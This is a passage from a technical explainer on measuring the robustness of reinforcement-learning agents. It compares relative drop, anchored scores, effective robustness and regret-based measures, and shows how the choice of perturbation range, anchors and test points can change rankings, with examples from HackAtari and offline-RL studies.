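The absolute drop stays the same, because the extra reward cancels in the subtraction. The relative drop does not. Write J for the agent's baseline return, d for its absolute drop and c for the constant added to every return:

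```
absolute drop:   (J + c) − (J − d + c) = d
relative drop:   d / J   becomes   d / (J + c)
```

The constant makes more difference to an agent with a low baseline return, because it is a larger share of that agent's total. This can reverse a ranking. Take agent A from the previous section, whose return falls from 3,000 to 2,400 at magnitude 0.2, and a weaker agent C, whose return falls from 1,000 to 780:

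| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 600 | 220 |
| Relative drop, original rewards | 600 / 3,000 = 20% | 220 / 1,000 = 22% |
| Relative drop, one extra point per step | 600 / 4,000 = 15% | 220 / 2,000 = 11% |

A looks slightly more robust with the original rewards, but C does with the extra point, even though neither agent behaves any differently. The order changes at c = 158, or about 0.16 points per step. As c grows, the ratio of the two denominators approaches 1, so the ranking by relative drop approaches the ranking by absolute drop. If one agent has the smaller relative drop and the other has the smaller absolute drop, a large enough constant will reverse the relative ranking.

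#### Why the length of the episode matters

The derivation holds only if episode length is fixed. If episodes can end early, an extra k points per step adds k × E[T] to the expected return, where T is the number of steps the agent completes. Suppose A stays upright for all 1,000 steps in the baseline environment but falls after 700 steps on average under the perturbation. One extra point per step then adds 1,000 to its baseline return but only 700 to its perturbed return. Its absolute drop rises from 600 to 900, and its relative drop is 22.5% instead of the 15% it would be with fixed-length episodes.

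In this case the measures should change, because the extra point per step changes the task. It rewards the agent for not falling, so a slow, careful gait may become better than a fast, risky one. Walker2d and Hopper work this way because their episodes end when the robot falls. HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length, so a constant per step is arbitrary there.

#### Returns below or near zero

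Ratios give misleading results when returns are negative. In FetchReachDense, one of the tasks in RobustRLlib, a robot arm moves to a target and its score is the negative of its distance from the target, so the best possible score is zero. If a perturbation lowers an agent's score from −1 to −2, its retention is −2 / −1 = 200% and its relative drop is −100%, so both measures show a gain even though the agent did worse.

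Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline score corrects the direction, but the ratio still exaggerates small drops near zero. An agent that falls from −0.1 to −0.2 has a relative drop of 100%, the same as one that falls from −1 to −2, although the first is still very close to the target. For a perfect agent, with a baseline score of zero, the ratio is undefined. A relative drop can also exceed 100% when a return starts positive and ends negative. On Ant, Nie and colleagues report that their strongest attack reduced the return of PPO, a standard algorithm, from 2,964 to −114. That is a relative drop of 104%, which makes no sense as a share of the reward. The error on the −114 is 217, so the true return may not have been negative.

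### Fixed reference points

One way to remove the arbitrary zero is to measure every return from that of a policy that acts at random:

```
adjusted retention = (J(π, δ) − R_random) / (J(π, 0) − R_random)
```

A constant added to every return now cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. Chen and colleagues give the random policy's score in FetchReachDense as −8.42. The agent whose return falls from −1 to −2 therefore retains 6.42 / 7.42, or 87%, of its advantage over the random policy, which is a reasonable description of the drop.

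The ranking can still depend on how much the random policy earns. If it earns nothing in the example with A and C, their adjusted relative drops are 20% and 22%. If it earns 500, they are 24% and 44%. But this difference comes from the random policy's return, which a tester can measure, and not from the designer's choice of a constant. The adjustment does not help with weak agents. If an agent earns only slightly more than the random policy, the denominator is close to zero, and small chance differences produce huge percentages. The random policy can also earn less than other useless policies, because a random walker falls almost at once while a motionless one collects its bonus.

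Adding a high reference point gives a scale that also allows comparisons between tasks. Chen and colleagues calculate

```
S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)
```

where R is the agent's average score and R_min and R_max are the task's anchors. Changing the units or the zero of the reward has no effect. If every return R becomes aR + b, with a greater than zero, the anchors change in the same way:

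```
(aR + b) − (aR_min + b)             a × (R − R_min)           R − R_min
---------------------------   =   -----------------------  =  -------------
(aR_max + b) − (aR_min + b)       a × (R_max − R_min)         R_max − R_min
```

As before, this assumes that b is the same for every agent. If b comes from a constant added to the reward at each step, it may differ between agents, because those that fall early accumulate the constant over fewer steps.

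Within one task, the anchored scale only rescales the return, so it doesn't change which agent earns more in a given environment. A drop in S is the absolute drop divided by the distance between the anchors, so a weak agent can still have a very small drop. If HalfCheetah gives the same rewards in both studies, the NR/PR-MDP figures from the table above become 14.0 in the baseline environment and 12.9 under attack, while TD3 goes from 80.7 to 50.5. The drops are 1.1 and 30.3 points, so the weaker agent still looks more robust. But because 100 is expert performance on this scale, the scores also show that NR/PR-MDP hardly does the task.

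#### Where the anchors come from

An anchored score is only as informative as its anchors. Chen and colleagues use the same anchors for a given task across every algorithm, training run and perturbation, but they don't obtain all the anchors in the same way. Where they can, they use published scores from D4RL, a collection of recorded data for testing algorithms. The table below includes IQL, a standard algorithm that learns from recorded data.

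| Task | Score of 0 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, a robot hand opening a door | Random policy (D4RL) | Expert (D4RL) |
| Lunar lander | Random policy | IQL in the baseline environment |
| Open maze | No goals reached | IQL in the baseline environment |
| U-shaped maze | Random policy | Limit set by how fast the agent can move |
| FetchReachDense | Random policy | Highest possible reward |
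| Car racing | Random policy | Return at which the task counts as solved |
| Pusher (an arm pushing an object) | Random policy | PPO in the baseline environment |
| Unitree G1 (a humanoid robot) | Return of zero | PPO in the baseline environment |

A score of 100 can therefore mean that an agent performs as well as is physically possible, as well as an expert, or only as well as one standard algorithm. An agent can score above 100 where the high anchor is a learned policy, but not on FetchReachDense.

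The differences affect averages over tasks. In the two mazes, the raw score is the number of goals reached in 300 steps. The anchors are 0 and 3.28 in the open maze and 0.23 and 5.5 in the U-shaped one, so losing one goal lowers the normalized score by 30 points in the open maze and 19 in the other. Equal drops wouldn't necessarily be right, since a goal may be harder to reach in one maze than in the other. But much of this difference comes from using a learned policy as the upper anchor in one maze and a physical limit in the other.

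When an anchor comes from a learned policy, the scale also depends on how well that policy was trained. Pusher's anchors, −146.2 and −23.97, are about 122 points apart. If the PPO agent had only reached −40, they would be about 106 apart, and every difference between agents on that task would be 15% larger. Anyone who reports anchored scores should publish the anchors and where they came from, as Chen and colleagues do, so that readers can convert the scores back into returns.

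Nie and colleagues use a standard agent as the high anchor throughout, so their normalized score is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the standard algorithm. They use the score to average learning curves over several tasks, not to measure lost reward. The scale is easy to read, since anything above 1 beats the standard algorithm. They state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but OA-TD3 must score above 1 on HalfCheetah, where it earns 12,088 and TD3 earns 9,745. A poorly tuned standard agent would raise the score of every agent that performs better than random. For a robustness comparison, a fixed and well-documented expert is the safer choice where one exists.

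### Degradation can be negative

Some agents earn more under the perturbation than in the baseline environment, which makes their degradation negative. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) contains an early example. Its agents land a simulated spacecraft while an adversary that knows the policy alters the engine commands. The robust agents trained for 15,000 episodes with the adversary active at every step. Two versions of the attack limit the change to the commands differently, with ℓ1 tending to concentrate it on one engine command and ℓ2 spreading it more evenly.

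| Agent | Attack in the test | Baseline return | Return under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ1 | 2.21 | 0.74 | 67% |
| Standard | ℓ2 | 2.21 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Trained against ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 2.21 | 2.39 | −8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1.74 | 2.00 | −15% |

On this scale, a score above 2.5 means the craft landed and switched off its engines, and a score below 1.0 means it crashed or flew out of the frame. The robust agents clearly withstood the attacks much better than the standard agent. Whether they improved under attack is less certain, because the gains of 0.18 and 0.26 are small compared with the reported spreads of about 0.5 to 0.6.

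Tan and colleagues call the gains counterintuitive and attribute them to a tradeoff in adversarial training, which makes an agent good under attack but slightly worse without one. This fits the ℓ2 agent, which scored 1.74 in the baseline environment, compared with 2.21 for the standard agent. It fits the ℓ1 agent less well, since that agent matched the standard one. A more general explanation is that these agents had never trained without the adversary, so removing it put them in unfamiliar conditions. A drop measured from δ = 0 describes the loss from leaving familiar conditions only if the agent trained at δ = 0.

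Ranking agents by drop is even less reliable when degradation is negative. The ℓ2 agent has the best relative drop in the table, but it earned less than the ℓ1 agent both with and without an attack. The two agents faced different attacks, so their returns under attack are not directly comparable, but the ℓ2 agent's lower baseline return clearly improves its relative drop. An alteration can also raise returns by making the task easier for every agent, a separate problem discussed in a later section.

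Testers should report negative values as they are, because replacing them with zero hides that an agent depends on conditions absent from the baseline environment. Averaging can hide this too. An agent that gains 15% in one altered environment and loses 15% in another has an average drop of zero, the same as an agent whose return never changes. Very small gains may be noise. On Walker2d, for example, Nie and colleagues found that the return of a PPO agent trained with random changes to its actions rose from 4,366 to 4,393 when they added such changes in the test, with errors of around 200 on both figures.

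Reporting both returns also helps here, as does dividing every return by the same number, which stops the ℓ2 agent's low baseline return from raising its score. With every return in the spacecraft table divided by the standard agent's baseline return of 2.21, the standard agent scores 33% and 27% under the two attacks, while the ℓ1 agent scores 108% and the ℓ2 agent 90%.

### Comparing an agent with what its baseline score predicts

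Taori and colleagues proposed a different remedy for image classifiers, which they call effective robustness. Instead of asking how far a model's score fell, they ask whether the model did better on the altered test than its score on the standard test would predict. They first fit a trend to 78 standard models, which gives a predicted altered score β(x) for any standard score x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

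```
ρ(f) = altered score of f − β(standard score of f)
```

A model on the trend has ρ = 0, however large its drop. The trend fitted the standard models almost perfectly on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a widely used set of labeled photographs. Most techniques meant to add robustness to such natural changes in the photographs left models close to the trend. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, but even their gains were small, and 2.1 percentage points was among the larger ones.

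A tester can also calculate effective robustness from returns. Suppose the tester trains many standard agents to different levels of skill and finds that their return under a perturbation is about 100 + 0.7 times their baseline return. Agent A, with a baseline return of 3,000, should earn 2,200 under the perturbation. It earns 2,400, so its effective robustness is +200. Agent C, with a baseline return of 1,000, should earn 800 and earns 780, so its effective robustness is −20. If every return rises by 1,000, the fitted line shifts with them and both values stay the same, so with a straight-line fit, effective robustness doesn't depend on where the reward scale puts zero.

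But a weak agent can still score well. A walker that stands still and earns 1,000 in both environments also beats its predicted 800 by 200, which ties it with A. To guard against this, Taori and colleagues added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the altered score of a model with a robustness technique minus that of the same model without it. They consider a technique useful only if both measures are positive.

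One of their tests, in which a classifier had to label the hardest of several similar video frames, shows why both measures are needed. Models trained against adversarial changes to images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 percentage points, but their relative robustness, averaged over models with one common architecture, was −8.5 points. On the hard frames, they were more accurate than their reduced accuracy on ordinary frames predicted, but less accurate than the same kind of model without adversarial training.

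In reinforcement learning, the main difficulty is establishing the trend. A tester would need standard agents with a wide range of baseline returns, and a separate fit for every task and perturbation magnitude. A trend must also exist, and even for image classifiers it is not always simple. On a set of photographs chosen because one model, ResNet-50, had mislabeled them, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among more accurate models, scores rose rapidly with baseline accuracy. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines, one on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy. A perturbation designed to defeat one agent could bend the trend in the same way.

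## How much of the loss comes from the task becoming harder?

Some perturbations reduce every agent's reward, even that of an agent that responds perfectly. If a walker's motors deliver half their usual torque, probably no policy can make it walk as fast as before. Part of the lost reward then comes from this new limit and doesn't measure how well the agent copes. Other perturbations make the task easier, and an agent's return can rise even though it misses most of the extra reward available.

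To separate these effects, write J\*(δ) for the best attainable return, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve in the environment altered by δ. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of that:

```
regret(π, δ) = J*(δ) − J(π, δ)
```

The agent's return is therefore J\*(δ) minus its regret. Substituting this into the absolute drop gives

```
J(π, 0) − J(π, δ)
    = [J*(0) − regret(π, 0)] − [J*(δ) − regret(π, δ)]
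    = [J*(0) − J*(δ)] + [regret(π, δ) − regret(π, 0)]
```

The fall in J\* is the part of the drop that comes from the task, and it is the same for every agent. The rest is the change in the agent's own regret. Take two new made-up agents, A and B, and a perturbation that lowers the best attainable return from 3,000 to 2,000:

| | Baseline environment | Perturbed environment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
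| Best attainable return | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Return of A | 2,800 | 1,900 | 900 |
| Return of B | 2,200 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Regret of A | 200 | 100 | |
| Regret of B | 800 | 200 | |

The perturbation lowers the best attainable return by 1,000. A's return drops by 900 because its regret, the gap between its return and the best attainable, shrinks by 100. B's return drops by only 400 because its regret shrinks by 600. B loses less reward, but A is closer to the best attainable return in both environments.

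Subtracting the task's 1,000 from both drops doesn't correct the ranking, because B's drop is still 500 smaller than A's. B started with a large regret, which had more room to shrink. A's advantage shows only in the regrets themselves. Within one environment, regrets rank agents exactly as returns do, since J\* is the same for all of them. Knowing J\* helps when comparing results from different environments or measuring how much room for improvement is left.

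Measuring regret, the gap between the best attainable return and the agent's return, also helps when the task becomes easier. Suppose stronger motors raise the best attainable return from 3,000 to 3,600, and an agent's return rises from 2,800 to 2,900. Its regret grows from 200 to 700, even though its drop in return is −100, which looks like perfect robustness.

The definition of J\* depends on what the ideal policy is allowed to observe. If the perturbation adds noise to the observations, a policy that sees the true positions might still earn the full 3,000, but no policy that sees only the noisy ones could. Comparing an agent that sees noisy positions with a policy that sees the true ones therefore counts unavoidable losses against the agent. If an adversary tailors its attack to each policy, J\*(δ) is instead the highest return that a policy can guarantee against the worst attack within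 the limit δ.

### Worst-case return and maximum regret

A tester with a range of environments can look for the one where the agent's regret is largest instead of the one where its return is lowest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines this maximum regret over a class of models and calls the policy that minimizes it minimax optimal. The criterion is more commonly called minimax regret.

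Minimax regret and worst-case return can choose different policies. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give a very small example with two policies and two environments. The names and the last two columns are added here:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
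| Passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Active | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The passive policy's worst case is better by one point, but it occurs in an environment where neither policy achieves anything. The active policy has far less regret because it succeeds in the environments where the task can be done.

Dennis and colleagues credit minimax regret to Savage and the worst-case rule to Wald, who both wrote around 1950. They also prove that minimax regret will choose a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that every return is clearly a success or a failure, with a gap between the two groups wider than the spread within either. Such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap.

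PAIRED is a training method in which a program designs environments for an agent to practise in. A designer rewarded for lowering the agent's return can build mazes with unreachable goals. PAIRED instead has a second agent try the same maze and rewards the designer with the second agent's return minus the first's. An impossible maze gives the designer no reward, because both agents fail. On a hand-made labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-lowering designer and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization.

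The same thing happened in a version of Hopper where the designer applied extra torques to the joints. Dennis and colleagues raised the designer's strength from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the return-lowering designer could make the task impossible, and the agent's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. A worst-case test has a similar weakness. If the range includes an environment that no policy can handle, every agent may score about the same there, in which case the worst-case return doesn't distinguish them. Maximum regret gives that environment little weight.

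Regret has the opposite weakness of giving a lot of weight to environments where there is much to gain. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), which is about optimization in general, warns that a decision chosen to minimize regret may protect less against the worst case than one chosen for the expected conditions alone. Here is a made-up case:

| | Easy environment | Baseline environment | Hard environment | Maximum regret |
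|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable return | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | |
| Agent P | 6,000 | 2,800 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Agent Q | 7,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 3,000 |

P earns more than Q in the baseline environment and nine times as much in the hard one, but Q has the smaller maximum regret because it does better where rewards are plentiful. Someone worried about failures should choose P. However, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* also describes a problem in which regret has an upper limit but the worst-case cost does not, and a worst-case comparison would be useless there.

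### Finding a reference

Nobody knows the exact J\* for a task like the walker, so testers have to estimate it. In simpler problems it may be known. *Invariant Policy Learning*, for example, measures regret in simulated environments against the optimal policy for each one. Worst-case regret was bounded for a policy that used only an input whose relation to the reward is the same in every environment, but not for a policy that used a second, less stable input.

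For harder tasks, the most direct way to estimate J\* is to train a policy for each perturbed environment. *Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020) trained PPO policies to convergence in each of its environments and ran every policy in all the others. One set of environments had a four-legged robot in different winds. The highest return that any policy gets in an environment is an estimate of J\* for that environment. The policies could fail drastically outside their own environment, so a policy trained at δ = 0 is a poor reference anywhere else. This method requires many training runs, such as 50 for ten environments with five runs each.

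A trained policy usually falls short of the true optimum. If the shortfall is e(δ), then

```
estimated regret       = true regret − e(δ)
estimated fall in J*   = [J*(0) − J*(δ)] + [e(δ) − e(0)]
```

If the reference policy falls short of J\* by the same amount in both environments, the estimated fall in J\* is still correct. But a harder environment is often also harder to learn in, which makes the shortfall larger there and overstates how much of the loss comes from the task. In the example with A and B, suppose the reference policy earns 2,950 in the baseline environment and 1,700 in the perturbed one. The estimated fall in J\* is then 1,250 instead of 1,000, and A, which earns 1,900 in the perturbed environment, has a regret of −200. A negative regret means that the reference is too weak, unless it is due to chance. The tester can instead use the highest return of any known policy, including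 the agents under test, but this is still only a lower bound on J\*.

Regret estimates can also be too high. PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best episode minus the first agent's average. Dennis and colleagues found that this made training less noisy, but it would be biased as a measurement. Suppose both agents have the same policy, which earns 3,000 in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest. The best of four episodes averages about 2,810 and the mean is 1,500, so the estimated regret is about 1,310 even though the agents are identical.

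A policy trained for one environment also has an advantage that the tested agent may lack, because it knows in effect what δ is. Suppose a walker cannot tell a normal floor from a slippery one, and has only three gaits to choose from:

| Gait | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Mean | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 800 |
| Moderate | 2,600 | 1,700 | 2,150 | 400 |
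| Careful | 2,200 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 800 |

None of the three gaits keeps its regret below 400 on both floors. A walker that doesn't know which floor it is on will therefore have a regret of at least 400 on one of them, and more training wouldn't remove it. A fairer reference for this walker is the best single policy for the whole range. Finding it takes only one set of training runs, but the tester has to decide what "best" means. Here the moderate gait is best by the mean and by the maximum regret, while the careful gait is best by worst-case return. An agent can beat this reference in individual environments, as the fast gait does on the normal floor, so a negative regret is no longer a sign of an error. An agent with memory, which a later section covers, may work out which floor it is on and do better than any fixed gait.

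Two other references take less work but don't estimate J\*. A random policy needs no training, only a set of episodes in each environment, and its score shows whether the bottom of the scale has moved. Human players' scores show whether people find the altered task harder. However, the players must be recruited and paid, they can only play tasks that a person can control, and they may score far below the agents.

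### Atari games made easier

Testers can avoid estimating J\* if they are confident that a perturbation hasn't made the task harder, because any drop must then come from the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test agents. Its software, HackAtari, changes the memory of Atari games while they run, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most are meant to make the game easier. For example, the cars stand still in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and the opponent in Pong freezes after returning the ball.

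The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each, and played the variations without further learning. To measure the effect, Blüml and colleagues calculate

```
performance change = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|
```

where M is the agent's score, R is the score of a random agent, and the subscripts mark the modified and original games. A value of −100% means that the agent has become no better than random play. For an agent that beats random play in the original game, this is the adjusted retention from the previous section minus one, except that the random agent's score comes from each environment separately.

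Asterix shows why the separate scores matter. In one variation, the random agent's score rose from 219 to 2,063. A random agent learns nothing, so the variation itself must give more reward. The score of i-DQN, a variant of DQN, rose 56%, from 4,017 to 6,269, but the formula reduces this gain to 11%. For MDQN, another variant, the formula turns a 10% drop into a 48% drop.

Subtracting random scores accounts for a change in what random play scores, but not for a change in the highest achievable score. In the same variation, the score of another agent, IMPALA, rose from 3,543 to 240,218. i-DQN's performance change is still positive, even though its gap to the best of the six deep-learning agents grew from about 6,200 points in the original game to about 234,000 in the variation.

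In most variations, the agents' scores fell. The table gives scores before and after the change for two of the agents and for the human players:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
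| Breakout, player and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the deep-learning agents, yet its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts the agents learned. In Pong, for example, the opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to locate the ball from the opponent's position, which stops working when the opponent freezes. Agents given a list of objects instead of raw pixels mostly coped with color changes, but many still failed when the gameplay changed.

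Human players tested whether the variations made the games harder. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, then played the variation for another 15. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 people who finished. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. By the same formula, people lost about 37% in Ms. Pac-Man, while the deep-learning agents lost between 67% and 98%. The new maze may be harder, but that can't explain most of the agents' loss.

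This check has some weaknesses. Everyone played the original game first, so practice could have raised the later scores, although tiredness could have lowered them. People could also keep learning during the variation, but the frozen agents couldn't. People often started with very low scores, which left little room for a drop. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still scored about seven times the human average.

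A more basic problem is that the best attainable return may have fallen even though human scores rose. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer but also removes a source of points. Humans average 2,431 points in the variation, so at least that many are available and PPO's score of zero is a real failure. But the 13,525 points PPO earned in the original game may no longer be available.

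Training new agents on the variations would give a better estimate. Most of Blüml and colleagues' PPO training runs took 4 to 6 hours each, so three runs on each of the 15 variations would take 180 to 270 hours of GPU time. They had already trained about 120 PPO models for the study. They paid each human player £7 plus a bonus of up to £3, or at most £1,600 for the 160 who finished. They note that the size of a drop is hard to interpret without a standard scale of difficulty. The failures are convincing where agents score nothing and beginners with half an hour's practice score thousands, but the percentages are a less reliable measure of how much skill the agents lost.

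### Does the cause of a loss matter to the user?

When someone is choosing an agent to run a robot in one known environment, only the agents' returns in that environment matter. If A's return drops by 900 to 1,900 in the perturbed environment, the loss to the robot's owner is the same whether the motors or the policy caused it.

The owner needs to know the cause of the loss to choose a remedy. A's regret in the perturbed environment is 100, so a better policy could gain at most 100 points there, and recovering the rest of the loss would take stronger motors. If the best attainable return had stayed at 3,000, A's regret would be 1,100, and further training might well be worthwhile.

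The difference between lost reward and regret also matters when comparing environments. Suppose A loses 600 points when its sensors are noisy, and the best policy with the same noisy readings could still earn 3,000. Weak motors reduce A's reward by more, but its regret is 800 under sensor noise and 100 under weak motors, so a better agent would help more under sensor noise.

The same caution applies when comparing agents tested in different environments. An agent whose return drops by 900 when J\* falls by 1,000 may have a better policy than one whose return drops by 400 when J\* doesn't fall at all.

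## How does the perturbation range change which agent looks robust?

Very small perturbations don't reduce any agent's reward, and very large ones make every agent fail. Agents differ only at the magnitudes in between, so the measured gap between them depends on how much of the tested range those magnitudes make up. If the agents' degradation curves also cross, the range can determine which agent looks more robust.

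### Ceilings and floors

Take two made-up agents, F and G, that both earn 3,000 in the baseline environment and nothing once they fail. F's return falls in a straight line from 3,000 at magnitude 0.15 to zero at 0.25, and G's does the same between 0.25 and 0.35. G never earns less than F, but how much better it looks depends on the range:

| Range tested | Average return of F | Average return of G | G's lead | Worst-case return of F | Worst-case return of G |
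|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 600 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 600 | 900 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are at their ceiling and tie when the perturbation range extends to 0.1. When it extends to 0.25, the worst-case return makes G look perfect and F useless, but at 0.4 it shows no difference between them. The average return still separates them at 0.4, but widening the range to 1 cuts G's lead from 750 to 300 because the same area between the two curves is divided by a wider range. G's average is 1.5 times F's over both ranges, so the ratio doesn't shrink.

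*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) provides an example of a ceiling. Its robust agents learned by assuming, at each update, the worst outcome among three versions of the simulator. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. The robust agents did about as well as a standard agent in the baseline environment and kept more of their return than it did as the pole or pendulum got longer. A test with only small changes in length could have missed most of this benefit.

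In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) give an example of a floor from experiments on simulated legged robots. They multiplied each motor command by a factor that stayed fixed for the whole episode. At a perturbation strength of 0.3, every factor lay between 0.7 and 1.3. One test used random factors, and another used an evolutionary search to look for the combination that gave the lowest average return. Three of the algorithms (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) learned offline, using only recorded data, and three (PPO, SAC and TD3) learned online, by interacting with the simulator.

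On Hopper, the six agents earned between 1,631 and 3,597 in the baseline environment, and between 1,290 and 2,706 with random factors at strength 0.3. With adversarial factors at the same strength, all six earned between 282 and 487. Hopper gives a bonus of one point per step for staying upright, so most of the robots probably fell before the halfway point of the episode. The online agents averaged 426 and the offline ones 376, but a 50-point difference is little reason to prefer one agent over another if they all fall.

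Retention is especially misleading at the floor. If every agent falls to the same low return f, then

```
retention = f / J(π, 0)
```

and the agent with the lowest baseline return gets the highest retention. IQL had the lowest baseline return on Hopper, at 1,631, and kept 26% of it under attack. The other five kept between 12% and 14%, although three of them earned more than IQL under attack.

### Crossing curves

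F and G's curves never cross, so widening the range changes G's lead but can't put F ahead. Agents A and B from the earlier section on summary measures are different, because A earns more under small perturbations and B under large ones. The table shows their results when the tester starts at magnitude 0.1 and stops at different points:

| Last magnitude tested | Mean of A | Mean of B | Worst-case return of A | Worst-case return of B |
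|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 1,950 | 2,800 | 1,950 |
| 0.2 | 2,600 | 1,925 | 2,400 | 1,900 |
| 0.3 | 2,067 | 1,850 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.4 | 1,600 | 1,712.5 | 200 | 1,300 |

Agent A looks more robust by the mean if the perturbation range ends at 0.3, but agent B does if the range extends to 0.4. B already looks more robust by the worst case when the range ends at 0.3.

The worst-case return in each row is the return at the last magnitude tested. This happens whenever the return falls steadily as the perturbation grows. The "worst case over the range" is then the return in a single environment, which the tester picked by choosing where to stop. When a range extends in both directions from the baseline, the worst case is usually at one end. When several parameters vary together and the return falls as each one moves away from its baseline value, the worst case is at a corner of the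 range, where every parameter is at an extreme.

The average changes sides later than the worst case because A builds up a lead before the curves cross. With every magnitude up to d equally likely, A's average lead is

```
(1/d) × integral from 0 to d of [ J(A, δ) − J(B, δ) ] dδ
```

A stays ahead on this average until B's total lead after the crossing cancels A's total lead before it. The curves cross at about 0.24, but A is still ahead by 150 points on this average at d = 0.4. If A's return then fell to zero at 0.5 and B's to 900, B would overtake A on the average at about 0.46. Two testers who measured the same curves could therefore rank the agents differently if one stopped at 0.4 and the other at 0.5.

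The start of the range also matters. If a tester leaves out 0.1 as too mild, the mean over 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 is 1,200 for A and 1,633 for B, and B's narrow lead becomes a wide one.

#### Where the test points lie

The spacing of the test points can change which agent ranks higher, even when both ends of the range are fixed. On the four points from 0.1 to 0.4, B leads with a mean of 1,712.5 to A's 1,600. Adding the two mild settings from the earlier example, 0.05 and 0.15, raises A's mean to 1,983 but B's only to 1,792, so A leads.

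Spacing is a particular problem for parameters that testers multiply, such as mass. In the pushing task, Chen and colleagues vary the link masses from 0.03 to 32 times their usual values. They draw the multiplier evenly on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally large changes, so about half of the draws make a link lighter. If they drew it evenly on a linear scale, only about 3% would. An agent that copes well with heavy links but badly with light ones would look much better under the linear draw, even though the range is the same.

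A perturbation's severity also depends on how often it occurs, which a range of magnitudes doesn't capture. Gu and colleagues used their language-model adversary to attack a PPO agent controlling Ant, limiting the errors in the false readings to between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent's performance fell further when the attack came every 100 steps than when it came every 500, or about ten times rather than twice in a 1,000-step episode. The language model's errors also did more damage than random errors from the same range.

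### Rankings that change with the strength of an attack

Ayabe and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah show a change of order in trained agents. They trained the offline algorithms on recordings of a well-trained policy ("expert" data) and, separately, on recordings of a less well-trained one ("medium" data). Each row below averages three algorithms, and both perturbations have a strength of 0.3:

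| Agents | Baseline return | Random factors | Adversarial factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |

Over the same range of factors, the random test estimates the average return and the adversarial test estimates the worst case. The offline agents trained on expert data have the highest average return but the lowest worst-case return. Agents trained on lower-quality "medium" data get about half as much return as they do in the baseline environment, but more than five times as much in the adversarial test. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the medium data covering a wider variety of situations and actions.

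The offline agents trained on expert data score an average of 3,627 points more than the online agents without an attack, but 3,585 points less at an adversarial strength of 0.3. Their average curves therefore cross somewhere in between, at about 0.15 if both are straight lines. The offline agents might still have scored higher in a test at 0.1.

Ayabe and colleagues chose the perturbation strength by running adversarial tests on the offline agents only, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They settled on 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah because the drop in return for agents trained on expert data leveled off around there, and they reasoned that a stronger attack might hide the effect of more diverse training data. For Ant, they chose 0.5, where returns fell below zero. This is a reasonable way to find a strength that matters for offline agents, but it is less suitable for comparing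 them with online agents. At the strength chosen for HalfCheetah, the offline agents trained on expert data lose about 95% of their return, while the online agents lose only 42%. The online agents are more robust to that attack, but the result doesn't show that they would also get higher returns under a weaker one.

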